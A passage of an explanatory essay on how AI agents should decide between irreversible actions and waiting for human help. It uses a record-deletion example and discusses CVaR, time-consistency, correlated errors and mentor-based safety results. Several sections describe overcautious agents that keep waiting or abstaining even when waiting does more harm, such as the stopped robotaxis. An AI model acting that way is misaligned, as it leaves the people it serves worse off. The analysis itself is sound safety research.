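Expected cost works well as a test for many small, independent decisions. Suppose a company has 1,000 unanswered requests like this one, and the agents' errors are unrelated. Always deleting the records costs $400,000 on average, compared with $600,000 for always falling back, and there is about a 1% chance that deletion costs more. The worst 5% of outcomes average $8,000 for a single request, but slightly less than $600 per request across all 1,000. With enough independent decisions, deletion is the better choice by both CVaR and expected cost.

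The losses also have to be small compared with what the company can afford. A company that would go bankrupt after its first $20,000 loss can't rely on the next 999 requests to make up for it.

Avoiding risky actions can do harm, as the stopped robotaxis did in the San Francisco blackout. A rule that counts only the risks of acting will keep choosing to wait, however much harm waiting does. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, cite an earlier experiment in which always planning for the worst hurt agents' results more than it helped.

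Some tail-risk criteria also make an agent abandon its own plans. Suppose the agent minimises the average cost of the worst 25% of outcomes, and is choosing whether to delete or fall back if its question is still unanswered after an hour. When it sends the question, the plan to delete scores $495 and the plan to fall back scores $650, because only 28% of requests will still be open after an hour. It therefore plans to delete. After an hour of silence it recalculates, and now deleting scores $1,600 and falling back scores $600. It switches to falling back, although its first calculation already allowed for the silence.

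The 1% cap has the same problem. Deleting the records has a 2% chance of disaster, but only half of requests are still unanswered after about 12 minutes. So when the agent sends the question, a plan to delete the records if no one replies within 12 minutes has a 1% chance of disaster, which is within the cap. If the 12 minutes pass without a reply, the chance is 2% and deletion breaks the cap, even though the silence hasn't made the records any more or less likely to be duplicates.

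A plan is *time-consistent* if the decision-maker has no reason to revise it later, given what has happened by then. Pichler, Liu and Shapiro (2018), in *Risk averse stochastic programming*, warn that simply replacing the average with a measure of risk in a stopping problem can make the plan inconsistent. An inconsistent agent may never stop. *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency* (2026) gives the example of a smoker whose best plan is always to quit tomorrow.

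*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) notes that researchers have developed versions of CVaR to deal with this problem. Pichler and colleagues build the overall measure of risk from one-step measures, so that the calculation at each stage accounts for how options will be evaluated at the next. The agent can also avoid the problem by settling its rule for deletion before it asks and recalculating only if it learns something new.

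Expected cost is consistent from the start, and it can allow for caution. If the company would rather pay extra than lose customer data, it can count the loss as $35,000 instead of $20,000, and the agent will fall back. Majumdar and Pavone object that adjusting costs like this can turn into "cost function hacking" and produce irrational behaviour. That danger seems smaller when someone sets a single price in advance and can justify it.

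### Shared errors and uncertain probabilities

The argument from many independent decisions is weakest when copies of the same model make all of them. If one copy mistakes two customers called J. Smith for duplicates, the others will probably make the same mistake. In the extreme case, all 1,000 agents are right or all are wrong. Deleting the records still costs $400,000 on average, but that average now comes from a 2% chance of losing $20 million. The worst 5% of outcomes again average $8,000 per request. Majumdar and Pavone include this among their proposed principles for measuring risk: diversification brings no benefit when costs rise and fall together.

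The errors are more likely to be partly shared. Suppose the company is 90% sure that the model's error rate is 1%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 11%, perhaps because a recent import changed the format of customer names. The expected error rate is still 2%. Over 1,000 deletions, the company will probably lose about $200,000, but there is a 10% chance that it loses about $2.2 million.

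The 2% error rate is also hard to measure. If the agent has made one mistake in 50 past deletions, its measured rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 10.7%. The average cost of deleting could therefore be anywhere from $10 to more than $2,000. The choice between deleting and falling back depends on whether the rate is 2% or 3%, and telling those apart reliably would take more than a thousand past deletions. Past deletions may also be a poor guide, because the agent asks for help with the cases it finds difficult.

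A cautious company can use the highest plausible error rate instead of its best estimate. If it thinks the rate is between 1% and 5%, it assumes 5%. Deleting then costs $1,000 on average, so the agent should fall back. This is a form of *distributional robustness*, which means choosing the action with the best average outcome under the least favourable plausible probabilities. The range must be sensible, because a wide enough one would rule out almost any action.

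The company can also learn the error rate gradually. If it lets the agents delete only 50 sets of records at first, it should expect about one mistake or none at an error rate of 1%, and five or six at 11%. This limits the damage from a shared error if the company discovers mistakes quickly. If customers notice missing records only when they renew their contracts a year later, the company will not learn the error rate from the first 50 deletions in time to limit the damage.

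### When waiting is irreversible too

The advice to avoid irreversible actions assumes that some other option is reversible. The OECD points out that both sides of a decision may be irreversible. A government that delays protecting a fishery may lose the fish for good, and someone who builds a fishing fleet can't easily use the boats for anything else.

Suppose that while the migration is half done, there is a 1% chance every hour that incoming orders corrupt both databases, causing an unrecoverable loss of $20,000. This raises the holding cost by an average of $200 an hour, to $250. The agent should now fall back after about 37 minutes instead of 1.5 hours. If it refused to delete the records because of the 2% risk, and then held for ten hours without an answer, the risk of corrupting both databases would be almost 10%.

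A cap on the probability of disaster therefore has to cover the risk of waiting as well as the risk of acting. People tend to blame an agent more for deleting data than for failing to prevent its loss, so a company may write its rules only for actions. An agent following those rules could wait even when waiting is riskier than acting.

If falling back were irreversible too, because restoring the old database would erase the day's orders, the agent would have no safe option. A rule that forbids every irreversible step would then rule out every option, but the agent could still choose by comparing their losses using CVaR or expected cost.

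### Pessimistic agents

Some researchers have tried to prove that an agent can avoid catastrophes by asking for help. They model the agent as a learner that faces a long series of situations and can ask a *mentor* (a person or a trusted program) what to do.

Cohen and Hutter design an agent that assigns a probability to each of many possible models of the world. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches β, then chooses the plan with the best result under the least favourable of those models. For example, suppose the agent gives a 90% probability to an error rate of 1% and 10% to a rate of 11%. With a β of 80%, it considers only the first rate, expects a deletion to cost $200, and goes ahead. With a β of 95%, it has to include both, so it uses the higher rate, expects a cost of $2,200, and takes its fallback option instead.

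The agent lets the mentor choose when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every plan looks worthless in the worst case. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking falls to zero.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event, the agent can imagine a world exactly like the real one, except that the event ends all reward forever. Past experience can't rule this world out, because the event has never occurred. An agent with a high enough β therefore always takes it into account, and avoids causing the event unless the mentor chooses to. This works even if nobody has told the agent that the event is bad. The probability that the agent never causes the event first is at least

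1 − (1 − β)/(c · w)

where *w* is the agent's initial belief in the true model, and *c* is its initial belief in the imagined world divided by *w*. If *w* is 1% and *c* is 0.1, a 99% guarantee needs a β of 99.999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the agent starts with much more confidence in the true model.

The result covers only events without precedent. If the owner once deleted the wrong customer's records, the result does not guarantee that the agent won't do the same. The calculations are also intractable for any realistic set of models, and there is no limit on how long the agent may take to match its mentor.

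### How many questions an agent needs to ask

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues measure success by the chance of getting through every step without a catastrophe. That chance is the product of the chances at each step, so small risks compound. An action that is 98% safe has a 36% chance of going right 50 times in a row.

They first prove that asking for help isn't always enough to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose there are very many kinds of situation, each with its own safe action, and an answer about one doesn't help with the others. An agent that asks less and less often has to guess in most of them, so it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would.

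The agent can succeed if answers also apply to similar situations and the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn from examples. It asks when a situation is unlike any it has asked about, and otherwise mostly relies on what it has learned. As the number of steps grows, both its total extra risk relative to the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks approach zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, by Plaut and colleagues, extends this to agents that must also do their task well. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and makes their own choices, so doing the best it can after getting stuck in a bad situation doesn't excuse the agent for getting stuck.

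The number of questions can still be enormous. Over *T* steps, it grows roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where *n* is the number of features that describe a situation. Leaving out constants, an agent that takes a million steps would ask about 32,000 questions if one feature is enough, and about 530,000 if it needs ten. The proof also requires the agent to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which no existing method can do.

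### When the mentor answers late

In all three papers, the mentor responds before anything else happens, so the proofs don't cover what the agent should do while it waits for a late answer. The agent's own judgement is least reliable in the situations where it asks for help.

Suppose the data owner is a perfect mentor who never approves a harmful deletion, but the agent deletes the records after an hour without a reply. About one request in 180 still ends in an unrecoverable loss, so the chance of getting through 1,000 requests without one is about 0.4%. If the agent falls back instead, it avoids these losses, but each fallback costs $600, so the agent does worse than the mentor would have.

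Some learning problems have a simple fix for delayed answers. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies a learner that makes predictions and can ask to see the true outcome. If answers never take longer than *n* rounds, the learner can rotate among *n* copies of its method, so each copy has its answer before its next turn. Without delays, the limit on the learner's total loss over *T* rounds grows as *T*^(2/3). Each copy handles *T*/*n* rounds, so the combined limit is *n*^(1/3) times as large, and a maximum delay of 27 rounds triples it.

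This doesn't work for the migration, where some requests never get an answer, so there is no maximum delay. The learner also keeps making predictions before it receives feedback on earlier ones. That is acceptable when a good prediction can make up for a bad one, but an agent that deletes the records before it gets an answer has already done the harm.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent without a mentor, partly because an agent may have to act safely by itself until help arrives. In each situation, the agent can abstain and score zero, or act and risk an unlimited loss for a limited possible gain. Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent that always acts the first time can have an infinite expected loss. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no method can learn to do well, and the agent should always abstain.

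Liaw and Plaut's method acts only in fairly familiar situations, and stops acting in any group of similar situations once the evidence shows that acting there does harm. It allows some bad mistakes so that the agent can learn, but not catastrophic ones. They call the opportunities the agent misses in unfamiliar situations "the price of caution".

The method relies on the assumption that abstaining carries no penalty and is always safe, which doesn't hold for the migration or for a car stopped in an intersection. The method's agent also learns nothing while it abstains, whereas an agent waiting for help may still get its answer.
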